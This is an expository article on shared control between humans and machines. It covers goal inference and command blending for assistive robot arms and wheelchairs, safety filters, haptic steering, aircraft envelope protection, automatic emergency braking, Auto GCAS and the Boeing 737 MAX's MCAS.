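
Aronson and Short (2024) point out in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* that the evidence for a goal accumulates without limit, so the probability assigned to that goal can become too high. A user who has pushed towards A ten times and then changes their mind must push towards B ten times to make the two cups equally likely again. Aronson and Short suggest multiplying the accumulated evidence by a number k between 0 and 1 at every step, so that old inputs gradually lose their weight. With k at 0.5, the probability of A in this example never rises above 0.90, and a single push towards B brings it back to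 0.50. The drawback is that the estimate also stays less certain for users who have not changed their minds.

Javdani and colleagues avoid another source of false confidence by basing the estimate only on the user's inputs, not on the arm's movement. Otherwise, the machine would move the arm towards A, count that movement as evidence for A, and assign A a still higher probability.

The last step, combining the commands, is called arbitration. The simplest rule is the linear blend:

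u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the human's command, u_r is the machine's, and α is the machine's weight, between 0 and 1. At α = 0 only the human's command reaches the motors, and at α = 1 only the machine's does. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes that switching control back and forth, known as traded control, is a special case of blending in which α is always 0 or 1.

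Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa made this idea influential in 2013 under the name policy blending. According to Javdani and colleagues, they showed that many existing methods amount to blending with a particular rule for α. In their own experiments, α depended on the system's confidence in its prediction, which they calculated as

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest target and D is a distance beyond which the confidence is zero. If D is 20 centimetres, the confidence is 0 at 30 centimetres, 0.5 at 10 and 0.75 at 5. This measure rewards closeness rather than accuracy. A hand that passes B on its way to A raises the confidence too, although the user does not want B.

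### Why α is not the human's share of the decision

Suppose cup A lies in the positive direction and cup B in the negative. The user pushes towards A at full speed (+1), but the machine wrongly infers that the goal is B and commands −1. With α at 0.7, the blend is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, so the arm moves away from A at 40% of full speed. With α at 0.5, the arm stands still, and at 0.3 it moves towards A at 40% of full speed. If the machine had inferred A, the arm would have moved towards A at full speed for any α.

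It is tempting to say that at α = 0.7 the user had a 30% share in the decision. But the machine's command also depends on the user, because the machine infers the goal from the user's input. For a fixed α, a small change in the user's command changes the movement by

du/du_h = (1 − α) + α(du_r/du_h)

The term 1 − α is the joystick's direct effect on the motors, and the rest is its effect through the machine's inference. If the machine's command changes exactly as the user's does, du_r/du_h and the total are both 1 for any α. The total equals 1 − α only if the machine's command does not depend on the user's.

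An inference tends to jump between goals rather than shift smoothly, so comparing whole inputs is more informative. A counterfactual test would replace the person's input with another they could have given in the same situation, keep everything else the same, and check whether the outcome changes.

| Situation | Movement if the user pushes towards A | Movement if the user pushes towards B | What the user's choice changes |
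|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, machine infers the goal from the push | +1 | −1 | Which cup the arm moves towards |
| α = 0.7, machine infers the goal from the push | +1 | −1 | Which cup the arm moves towards |
| α = 0.7, machine has settled on B | −0.4 | −1 | Only how fast the arm moves towards B |
| α = 0.3, machine has settled on B | +0.4 | −1 | Which cup the arm moves towards, and how fast |

In the top row, the joystick sends nothing directly to the motors, but the user still chooses the goal, like a passenger giving a taxi driver an address. In the third row, the user's command has 30% of the weight but does not influence where the arm goes.

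The test result depends on how long the alternative input lasts. One opposing push may change nothing even if ten would have changed the goal, so a test of a fast action should include only as many inputs as the person had time to give. The result also depends on which outcome matters, since a user may be able to choose the cup but not the path to it, or the path but not the arrival time.

Control requires more than passing the test, since a machine that reversed every command would pass it. The outcome must also change to the one the person was aiming for. A person can decide and still fail the test, as the wearer of the backup stimulator that never acts would. The test measures only how much power a person had over an outcome, which a record of α cannot show.

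### Helping before the goal is clear

A system that waits for high confidence in its prediction of the user's goal may provide little help. In the feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, a blending system of this kind took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the required confidence and assisted only 31% of the time. But some movements are useful before the goal is certain. If all the pieces of food are on one plate, the robot can turn the fork the right way and move it towards the plate.

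Javdani and colleagues therefore let the machine choose the command a with the lowest expected cost across all the goals:

a = arg min Σ P(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

Here x is the position of the arm, u is the user's input, and Q_g is the cost of reaching goal g if the machine takes action a now. Suppose cost is measured in time, and moving forward would leave the arm four seconds from either cup, while moving left would leave it three seconds from A and six from B. If the cups are equally likely, the expected time after moving left is 4.5 seconds, so the machine moves forward. Moving left is better once the probability of A exceeds two thirds.

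An exact solution would also consider what the machine might learn about the user later, which takes too much computing for an arm that can move continuously in any direction. Javdani and colleagues use a shortcut called hindsight optimization, which plans as if the true goal will become known at the next step. A machine that plans this way never moves just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of information.

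In this system, the machine's velocity is added to the user's, so there is no fixed α. The arm also moves towards the goals when the user does nothing. Ten people with robotics experience used this system and a blending system to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each system. They were faster with this system and moved the joystick less, but they felt significantly less in control. On average they preferred the blending system, though not significantly. One participant acknowledged being a little faster but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

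The result was different for the harder feeding task, which 23 able-bodied people tried. Users preferred the new system to blending, and with it they more often got the piece of food they wanted, although the difference in success was barely significant (p = 0.0498). People may accept less control when steering by hand is difficult enough.

Users also adapted to the help. Some let the robot do most of the moving and pushed the joystick only to correct it. One user never pushed the joystick in one direction, because the arm always moved that way by itself. Javdani's inference assumes that people steer as if they had no help, so a user who relies on the robot gives it less evidence about the goal. Other users often pushed against the robot, even though it helped them finish sooner.

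### Two safe commands can add up to a collision

Blending can fail even when the human and machine commands are both sensible. Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a pillar. The user steers left, and the machine steers right because it has detected slightly more room there. Either path would be safe, but if the two commands are weighted equally, they cancel out and the wheelchair drives straight into the pillar.

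Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argues that no choice of weights solves this problem. Equal weights are unsafe. If the machine's weight is much greater, the machine overrides a user who has chosen a safe path, and if the user's is much greater, the user gets no assistance. These failures occur because the method reduces the machine's options to a single best path before taking the user into account.

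His alternative keeps all the options open and looks for the combination of human path, machine path and movement of other people that is most probable overall. The calculation favours machine paths that are safe and efficient and also close to what the user seems to want. In simplified form, each path gets the score

score = β exp(−(h − f)² / 2s)

where β is how good the path is on its own, h is the user's heading, f is the heading of the path, and s sets how much disagreement the system tolerates. Place the pillar at 0, with gaps at −1 on the left and +1 on the right. The machine rates the left gap at 0.4 and the right one at 0.6, and the user steers towards −0.8. With s at 0.5, the left gap scores 0.38 and the right gap 0.02, so the wheelchair goes left, where the user was heading. An equal blend of the user's command with the machine's favourite would have given +0.1, which is almost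 exactly the position of the pillar.

Trautman proves that the linear blend is a special case of his method and is optimal when the human and the machine each have only one plausible path. In that case, the weights depend on how uncertain each side is, as in cue integration theory. When either side has several plausible paths, blending is in general no longer optimal.

The proof is about a single combined command, whereas real systems compute a new one many times a second. A user who sees the pillar getting closer will probably steer harder to the left, and the machine may then calculate that the left gap is now better. So blending will not always cause a collision, but it relies on the user to notice the problem in time, which may not be possible in a fast action.

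A designer can also make the machine ignore any human command that seems to lead to a collision. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016), Trautman describes a thought experiment in which this goes wrong. A robot's operator hears a lift arriving and steers straight at the crowd waiting for it, knowing they are about to get in. The safeguard blocks the command, and the robot swerves to the edge of the corridor and gets in people's way. Trautman's method would keep the path through the crowd as an unlikely option, and the operator's command would make it the preferred one.

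Trautman did no experiments for the 2015 paper, and his examples assume that the system has a good model of how the human, the robot and the crowd affect each other. He acknowledges that designers do not have this model in advance and have to approximate it. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) reports that others have since used the method for wheelchair navigation, and that work on combining commands still often begins with the linear blend.

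### Copilots that learn when to step in

The methods so far need a list of goals or a model of the surroundings. In 2018, Reddy, Dragan and Levine replaced both with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2022) describe the resulting copilot in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*. It observes the situation and the user's command and estimates the long-term value of every possible action. From the actions whose value is close enough to that of the best one, it then picks the one most similar to the user's. If the user's action is worth 4, a slightly different one 8 and the best one 10, a copilot that accepts anything worth at least 7 will choose the slightly different action, while one that accepts anything worth at least 3 will keep the user's.

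Tan and colleagues instead limit how often the copilot may intervene. One version gives it a budget, such as 20 interventions per game, after which it has to accept whatever the user does. Another subtracts a penalty λ from its reward each time it intervenes and adjusts the penalty automatically:

λ ← λ + η(I − c)

Here I is 1 if the copilot has just intervened and 0 otherwise, c is the intervention rate the designer wants, and η is a small step size. With c at 0.1, each intervention raises the penalty by 0.9η and each moment without one lowers it by 0.1η, so the penalty stays level on average when the copilot intervenes 10% of the time.

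The researchers tested these designs on two video games, one about landing a spacecraft and the other about running and jumping through a level. They report higher scores and fewer interventions than with the copilot of Reddy and colleagues. However, the players were programs. One imitated a slow pilot by repeating its previous action 80% of the time, and another imitated a careless pilot by acting at random 25% of the time. Both were otherwise expert players with the same aim as the copilot, so the tests did not cover a person with a different aim. In the landing game, for example, the reward favours one landing site, so the copilot would treat a pilot's attempt to land elsewhere as a mistake.

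A low intervention rate is also weak evidence that the user controls the outcome. A wheelchair copilot could carry out 99 of the user's commands unchanged and overrule the one that chooses between two corridors. The counterfactual test would detect that the copilot determined the route. An intervention budget can also run out before the user most needs help.

Engineers can also build copilots from generative models. A diffusion model, which can generate images by removing noise step by step, can learn from recordings of skilled operators. The copilot adds noise to the user's command, and the model removes it to produce a command that a skilled operator might have given. Adding more noise corrects the command more but preserves less of what the user asked for, so the amount of noise plays a similar role to α. Like α, it is a weak measure of control because the corrected command still depends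 on the original one.

### Letting people set the machine's weight

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) gave 24 people a joystick, a robot arm and a dial that set α. The blend determined only the arm's direction. The joystick set the speed, up to 0.1 metres per second, and the arm moved only while the user pushed the joystick. Even at α = 1, users could therefore decide when to move and stop at any time by letting go.

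Participants did not use the dial in the first part of the study. They picked up a small can ten times, in five pairs of attempts, without knowing the value of α. After each pair, they judged which attempt had involved more assistance and rated their sense of agency during the second attempt on four five-point questions, such as whether the arm had moved as if it were "obeying my will". Most participants noticed a difference of 0.2 in α but not one of 0.1.

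The ratings fell as α rose, and the drop was significant at every step except from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 1. The arm took longer paths to the can with less assistance. Path length and sense of agency correlated at 0.52 across all 120 rated attempts, which Collier and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between performance and agency. Since α affected both, the correlation does not show that people who feel more in control at the same α perform worse. On some attempts with high assistance, participants took a nearly ideal path and still rated their agency above neutral.

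These results look different from those of Ueda and colleagues, whose participants did not feel less in control until assistance exceeded 90%. One reason may be that Ueda's participants did not know about the assistance. Another may be that Collier's robot had only one goal, so the machine's commands always pointed straight to the can, whatever the user did with the joystick. In this special case, 1 − α does measure the user's influence on the direction, which was zero at α = 1. People might have felt more in control at the same α if the robot had needed to work out which of several objects they wanted.

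In the second part, participants picked up a water bottle and a golf ball on a tee, four times each, and could use the dial to change α before or during every attempt. The dial started at 0.5.

| Setting over the 192 attempts | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Average α at or close to 0.5 | 53.6% |
| Average α around 1 | 20.3% |
| α = 0 | 4.7% |
| No change during the attempt | 66.7% |
| A change large enough to notice | 15.6% |

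About half the attempts therefore stayed at or close to the value the researchers had chosen. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point may have biased people, and suspect that using the dial while steering took too much attention. Whoever sets the default may in practice decide how a person and a machine share control, even if the person is free to change it. The researchers collected no agency ratings in this part of the study, so it does not show whether choosing α makes people feel more in control.

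In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people how much agency they would feel with four household robots. On a five-point scale, their model predicts 3.4 for a robot that users steer themselves, 2.5 for one that acts autonomously after users have taught it, 1.5 for one programmed by the manufacturer, and 1.4 for one operated remotely by a stranger. Participants seemed to mind control by outsiders more than automation, which fits the idea that people can decide by setting a rule in advance. For risky tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, they mostly preferred to steer the robot themselves. But they only read descriptions of the robots, so their answers reflect what they expected to feel.

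All of these tasks are slow. At Collier's top speed, a robot hand moves 3 to 5 centimetres in the 300 to 500 milliseconds of a choice reaction, and a user who sees it going the wrong way can easily correct it. A car at 50 km/h travels 4 to 7 metres in that time. A fast action also gives the machine less information, because a person may make only one or two distinct movements before the action ends. The formulas still apply, but these experiments do not show how people would experience a blend they have no time to correct.

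### When the human's command is also an estimate

The blend treats u_h as what the human wants, which is reasonable for a joystick in a steady hand. With a brain-computer interface, u_h is the output of a decoder, a program that estimates the intended movement from brain signals, so the user depends on a machine even at α = 0.

Giving the machine more weight can therefore bring the movement closer to what the person intended. Suppose the user intends +1 but the decoder gives only +0.2, so the arm moves at 0.2 without assistance. If the machine infers the goal correctly and its weight α is 0.7, the blend is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76. But the machine often infers the goal from the same decoder's output. If an output of −0.5 leads it to infer the wrong goal and command −1, the blend is 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.85, which is worse than the decoder's output alone.

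Cameras can help by adding information that the decoder does not provide. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, found that people grasped objects better when a vision-guided robot contributed to the movement. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes other systems that use the brain signal only as a trigger, carrying out an entire movement as soon as they detect a certain mental state, such as the user imagining a movement. These systems do the task well, but users prefer more control. Of the studies covered by *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*, 27% explicitly discussed shared control, mainly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation.

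Better performance is weak evidence that such a system carries out the user's decisions. If only one object is on the table, a robot with a camera can pick it up without any signal from the brain. The counterfactual test needs some changes here because experimenters cannot set a person's intention the way they can move a joystick. They can instead ask the user to aim for different objects and count how often the arm picks up the right one. They can also replace the brain signal with random noise to measure how much the machine achieves by itself.

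Prosthetic hands often divide the action differently. *Recent trends in assistive technology for mobility* describes a camera-equipped hand from the University of Aalborg. The user aims the hand, turns it and triggers the grasp, and the system chooses the type and size of the grasp from pictures of the object. Thirteen people without disabilities operated it successfully. The user chooses the object and the moment, so the machine mainly takes over details that people leave to their motor intentions when they reach with their own hand. These details can still matter. Passing a pair of scissors to a friend requires a different grasp from cutting with them, and a picture of the scissors does not show which the user intends.

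### Goals that are not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, so one of them will look likely even if none is right. Suppose a user wants to open the fridge, but the list contains only cups A and B. The user's inputs would have a probability of 1% if the goal were A and 0.1% if it were B. The system then gives A a probability of 91%, although the inputs fit neither cup well. A designer can add an entry for "something else". If this entry starts out as likely as each cup and gives the same inputs a probability of 5%, the estimate for A falls to 16%.

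Without such an entry, the user may be unable to get what they want. Aronson and Short calculated which movements a user can produce when only the machine's command reaches the motors. In open space, a system that plans across all its goals always moves the arm into the region between them. With three objects on a table, this region is the triangle with the objects at its corners. Within the triangle, users can steer indirectly by changing the probability the system assigns to each object. If objects A and B are 50 centimetres apart and the system gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, the arm settles 20 centimetres from A. But no input can take the arm out of the triangle, so a user who wants a phone at the edge of the table cannot reach it. They would fail the counterfactual test for this goal, even though the arm seems to respond to everything they do.

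The analysis assumes a simple measure of progress towards each goal and involved no human participants. It also does not fully apply to the arm that Javdani and colleagues built, because users' own commands also reached the motors, so they could push against the assistance. They would still have had to do this to reach anything that was not on the machine's list of goals.

In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey let a robot arm learn new goals from repetition. The first few times a user opens the fridge, they have to steer the arm all the way. The robot stores these movements and later imitates them when the user's inputs start to look similar. A separate program judges whether the current inputs resemble earlier ones. If they do not, the robot's commands get less weight and control returns to the user. The researchers report that this works about as well as existing methods for known tasks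 and better for new ones. They ran three user studies, including a pilot with one disabled person who regularly uses such an arm.

Handing back control respects the user's goal but leaves them with the same awkward joystick and no help. It also works only if the robot can detect early on that the goal is unfamiliar. Someone reaching past the fridge door for a shelf beside it will at first make the same movements as someone opening the fridge, so the robot will help with the wrong task until the two paths separate.

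## When the machine limits or overrules the human

When a driver steers left and a lane-keeping assistant turns the wheel right, designers have decided in advance which one prevails. They can build a machine that people can overpower, one that limits what people can command, or one that acts without a command.

### Guidance that a person can overpower

In haptic shared control, the machine applies force to the wheel or stick that the person is holding. A driver can feel which way the machine is steering and go along with it or push against it. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, note that under common design guidelines, people should interact continuously with the automation, know how much authority it has and keep the final say. A force on the wheel can meet all three guidelines. Flemisch and colleagues (2003) compared such a vehicle to a horse. A rider loosens the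 reins to let the horse find its own way and tightens them to take back authority, so control never has to switch abruptly from one to the other.

In a simple version, the motor applies this torque to the steering wheel:

T = T_s + K(θ_d − θ)

Here θ is the wheel's angle, θ_d is the angle the machine has calculated, T_s is the torque that would hold the wheel at θ_d if the driver let go, and K is the stiffness with which the motor resists the wheel being turned away from θ_d. In *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018) call this stiffness the level of haptic authority. They point out that designers usually keep it constant and have no guidelines for choosing it.

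If the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees away from the machine's angle and K is 0.2 newton metres per degree, the driver has to resist an extra 2 newton metres, which takes little effort. If K is 1, that rises to 10 newton metres, or a little over 50 newtons at the rim of an ordinary wheel. Under United Nations rules, a driver should need no more than 50 newtons to override a lane-keeping system.

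In a 2005 driving-simulator study by Griffiths and Gillespie, eleven people followed their lane at least 30% more accurately with guidance from a motorised wheel, and needed to look at the road 29% less. However, *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2019) reports that drivers prefer weak guidance, so a designer has to balance performance against acceptance. An earlier system by Abbink and Mulder stiffened the wheel as the car moved away from the centre of the lane. This made the driver and the motor work harder against each other, because drivers are often content with a path that is good enough. Zwaan and colleagues instead based the stiffness on how soon the car would cross the edge of the lane, which leaves drivers freer to choose their own path within it.

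Wrong guidance is harder to resist in a fast movement. Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, had 22 people move a handle to one of three targets, which took about half a second. A motor pushed the handle with up to 10 newtons for 300 milliseconds, starting 200 milliseconds into the movement. It pushed towards the correct target in one block of trials, towards a wrong one in another, and not at all in a third. People missed the correct target on only 2.7% of all trials, and the wrong pushes did not slow them down significantly.

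On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their agency at 0.76 without the force, 0.68 with correct guidance and 0.56 with wrong guidance. The researchers' summary reports stronger agency with appropriate help, but it was stronger only than with wrong guidance, and that difference was not quite significant. The wrong pushes came in a block of 135 trials, so participants could learn to expect them. A driver is more likely to meet wrong guidance after hours of correct guidance, with no reason to expect it.

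### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A safety filter sits between the person's command and the motors. Unlike a force on the wheel, the person cannot overpower it. At every moment, it chooses the command closest to the person's that keeps the system safe:

u* = arg min ‖u − u_h‖², subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x)

The symbols mean the following:

- u_h is the person's command, u is any command the filter could send, and u* is the one it does send.
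- x is the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
- f(x) is how the state would change without a command, and g(x) is how a command alters that change.
- h(x) is the safety margin. It is positive inside the set of safe states, zero at its edge and negative outside. Engineers call h a control barrier function.
- ∇h(x) is how the margin changes with the state, so the whole left side is the rate at which the margin would change under command u.
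- γ is a positive number that sets how quickly the margin may shrink.

When a wheelchair drives straight at a wall, the margin h is its distance from the wall and the command u is its speed. The margin shrinks at the rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ γh. With γ at 1 per second, a user who asks for 0.8 metres per second gets it at a distance of 2 metres, but gets only 0.5 at half a metre and 0.1 at 10 centimetres. The filter never interferes with backing away.

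The wheelchair will never hit the wall if the model is right, the wheelchair starts in the safe set, and a permissible command always exists. This guarantee covers only the hazards that the designer wrote into h and that the sensors measured correctly. The user can still reach every outcome the filter classifies as safe but loses all the others, including any it excludes by mistake, such as the path through the crowd in Trautman's thought experiment about the lift.

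### Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft ones

Airliners have had computer-enforced limits since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988. In normal operation, the computers on an Airbus prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. They also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because the wing stalls and loses lift if that angle is too steep. Pilots call these limits flight-envelope protection.

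Boeing chose limits that pilots can override. On a 777, the control wheel pushes back when the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, and the column becomes heavier near a stall, but a pilot who uses enough force can still go further.

The case for the Airbus approach is that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and climb nearly as steeply as the aircraft can. The computers prevent a stall, so the pilot does not have to search for the limit by feel. On an aircraft without this protection, a frightened pilot may pull too hard and stall, or pull too gently for fear of stalling.

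Supporters of Boeing's approach reply that designers cannot foresee every emergency. They often cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet in 1985. The crew recovered with a pull of around 5 g, which bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, and then landed in San Francisco. An Airbus would have limited the pull to 2.5 g. Regulators require the structure to withstand one and a half times the load it is designed for, so a hard limit prevents pilots from using strength that the aircraft normally has. But nobody knows whether the crew needed to pull that hard to recover, and controls with built-in limits might have prevented the dive.

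Accident rates cannot easily show whether soft limits, which the pilot can override, are safer than hard limits, which the pilot cannot, because Boeing and Airbus aircraft also differ in age, routes and crew training. The better choice depends on whether the pilot or the computer is more likely to be wrong when they disagree. A soft limit is better when the pilot may know something the computer doesn't and has time to push through. If the pilot has no time to judge how hard to pull, a hard limit is better, provided the sensors are right. When Airbus computers detect that the sensors disagree, they can withdraw some of the protection, as happened before the crash of Air France 447.

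### Braking at the last possible moment

An automatic emergency brake does more than limit the driver's actions, because it brakes without a command from the driver. Designers can keep it from interfering with ordinary driving by making it wait until a crash is almost unavoidable.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

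d = v² / 2b = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

where v is the speed and b is the deceleration. At 20 m/s, the car covers 25 metres in 1.25 seconds. A driver who first noticed the obstacle at this distance and took the average 1.1 seconds to respond would travel 22 metres before pressing the pedal. The car would then hit the obstacle at about 68 km/h. A brake that waits until 25 metres therefore takes hardly any chance to stop away from a driver who has not already begun to respond.

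Automatic braking can still interfere with a driver who intends to swerve. Moving 2 metres sideways with a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, or 18 metres at 20 m/s. The driver could start the swerve as late as 7 metres, or about a third of a second, after the automatic brake comes on. This is one reason to let drivers interrupt the braking, although they would have very little time to do it.

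The safety filter can describe the same brake. Let the margin be the distance left over after a full stop, h = d − v²/2b, where d is now the distance to the obstacle. The condition then requires braking of at least

u = b(1 − γh/v)

whenever this is above zero. With γ at 1 per second, the brake begins gently at 45 metres and demands 4 m/s² at 35 metres if the car is still travelling at 20 m/s. With γ at 10, it does nothing until 27 metres and then brakes almost fully within 2 metres. The smaller value makes for a smoother stop, but it would intervene in many situations that drivers were about to handle themselves.

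To wait safely, the system also needs an accurate estimate of the road's grip. If the surface is wet and allows braking at only 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the system assumed a dry road and waited to brake until the car was 25 metres from the obstacle, the car would hit it at about 44 km/h.

At higher speeds, the last moment when braking can prevent a crash comes earlier. At speed v and braking deceleration b, a car that doesn't slow down covers its stopping distance in a time of v/2b, which rises from 1.25 seconds at 72 km/h to 2.5 seconds at 144 km/h. With 2.5 seconds left, many attentive drivers could still respond in time to make the crash much less severe. To prevent a high-speed crash altogether, the machine has to act while the driver still has options, and on evidence from objects that are further away.

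### What automatic brakes prevent

The best evidence from real roads comes from PARTS, a partnership between car makers and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its study *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. The analysts compared crashes that automatic braking could have affected with crashes that it could not have affected, which corrected for differences in how much the cars were driven. They also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

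| Crashes of equipped cars compared with unequipped ones | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Hitting the vehicle in front, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Hitting the vehicle in front, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |

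The overall reduction was 45.5% for cars of model years 2015–2017 and 51.6% for those of 2021–2023. The smaller effect on the worst crashes fits the braking calculation, since many of these crashes involve high speeds.

These figures do not show how often the machine braked for the driver. Every car with automatic braking in the study also had a collision warning, so some drivers may have heard the warning and braked in time themselves. The analysts knew which systems the factory had fitted but not whether those systems were switched on. If many drivers had switched them off, automatic braking would work better when on than the figures suggest.

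An American rule from 2024 requires much more of automatic emergency braking than current systems reliably deliver. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), brake for one at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA estimated that this would save at least 360 lives a year. A car makers' association objected that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from 2029 to 2031, after tests in which systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light.

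### Brakes that act for no reason

An automatic brake that engages by mistake can cause a crash, because the driver behind does not expect it. The PARTS figures for front-to-rear crashes count only cars that hit the vehicle ahead, so they leave out cars that braked by mistake and were hit from behind.

In 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States because their brakes could engage suddenly and earlier than drivers would expect. TFLcar's *Hyundai Recalls More than 421,000 Tuscon, Santa Cruz Vehicles for Unintended Braking* (2026) lists 376 reports over about 18 months, including four rear-end crashes with four injuries. That is about one report for every 1,100 vehicles, though many incidents probably went unreported. Hyundai's remedy was new software that braked closer to when drivers would expect. So at least part of the problem was early braking, which left drivers less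 time to deal with the hazard themselves.

Other false activations happen when the system misjudges where an object is. In November 2026, the truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks whose radar software could revert to the wrong setting. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* explains that the software then treated the radar as further left than it was, so the truck could brake for something in the next lane. Paccar knew of eight reports and no injuries, and estimated that 0.1% of the trucks had the fault. In an earlier federal investigation into Freightliner and Western Star trucks, investigators reviewed hundreds of reports of false activations, including 24 that involved a crash and one that involved a death.

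Drivers' complaints about unwanted braking sometimes concern functions other than the emergency brake. NHTSA spent four years investigating Tesla cars that slowed by 10 to 20 mph on clear roads. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that the cruise control and automated driving functions caused the slowing. Complaints rose after Tesla stopped using radar, but they also rose after publicity about a recall, so complaint counts are a poor measure of how often machines brake by mistake. Calculating the rate would require records of every activation and the distance driven.

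### Pulling a fighter jet out of a dive

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is roughly a fighter jet's equivalent of automatic emergency braking in a car. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, writes that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Some of these pilots had lost consciousness in a tight turn, and others had become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target.

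The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It continually calculates what would happen if it rolled the wings level and pulled up at about 5 g. As long as that manoeuvre would clear the ground, the system does nothing. Just before it would be too late for the manoeuvre to work, the system takes control, performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

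The calculation resembles the one for the car. A jet descending at an angle of 30 degrees at 200 m/s loses about 140 metres before it levels out if it pulls up at 5 g. It would lose the same height in 1.4 seconds if it kept descending. A pilot who needed one second to react would lose another 100 metres. The real system also has to allow for the time needed to roll the aircraft and for errors in the map.

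Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a system that acted early would be useless to them. The designers therefore required the system first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, which operates the US Air Force's fighters, specifies that the system should activate only when necessary to avoid hitting the ground. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override it.

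The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. This is the Air Force's own count, and the page is undated. In December 2026, JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quoted the manufacturer as claiming that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Neither count seems to include the recovery of an F-22 over Alaska, which Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes as the only completely confirmed save of a stealth fighter.

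A save is easier to establish here than with a car brake, because the recorded flight path shows where the aircraft was heading. In two cases over Nevada that Popular Science describes, the pilots had passed out, so they could neither recover by themselves nor veto the recovery. Their connection to the manoeuvre is what they knew and accepted beforehand, since pilots train with the system and none of them wants a dive to continue while they are unconscious. The override matters more to a pilot who is awake and knows exactly how low they are, because that pilot can actually disagree with the manoeuvre.

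### MCAS and the crews who did not know about it

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to counter this by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail, to lower the nose. MCAS acted without a command from the crew, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

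MCAS read only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS could move the stabiliser to push the nose down for about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they let go. On earlier 737s, pilots could also stop the stabiliser from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the column, which was their most natural reaction. Boeing had disabled this for MCAS.

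Two aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. On the first, Lion Air Flight 610, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. On the second, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the crew knew of the first crash and cut the power to the stabiliser motor. But by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

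The pilots had minutes, so reaction time was not their main difficulty. They had to recognise a fault in a system that nobody had described to the first crew, while also dealing with false speed and altitude warnings and a shaking control column. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within a few seconds, but in one of its own simulator tests in 2012, a pilot took more than 10 seconds and called the result catastrophic.

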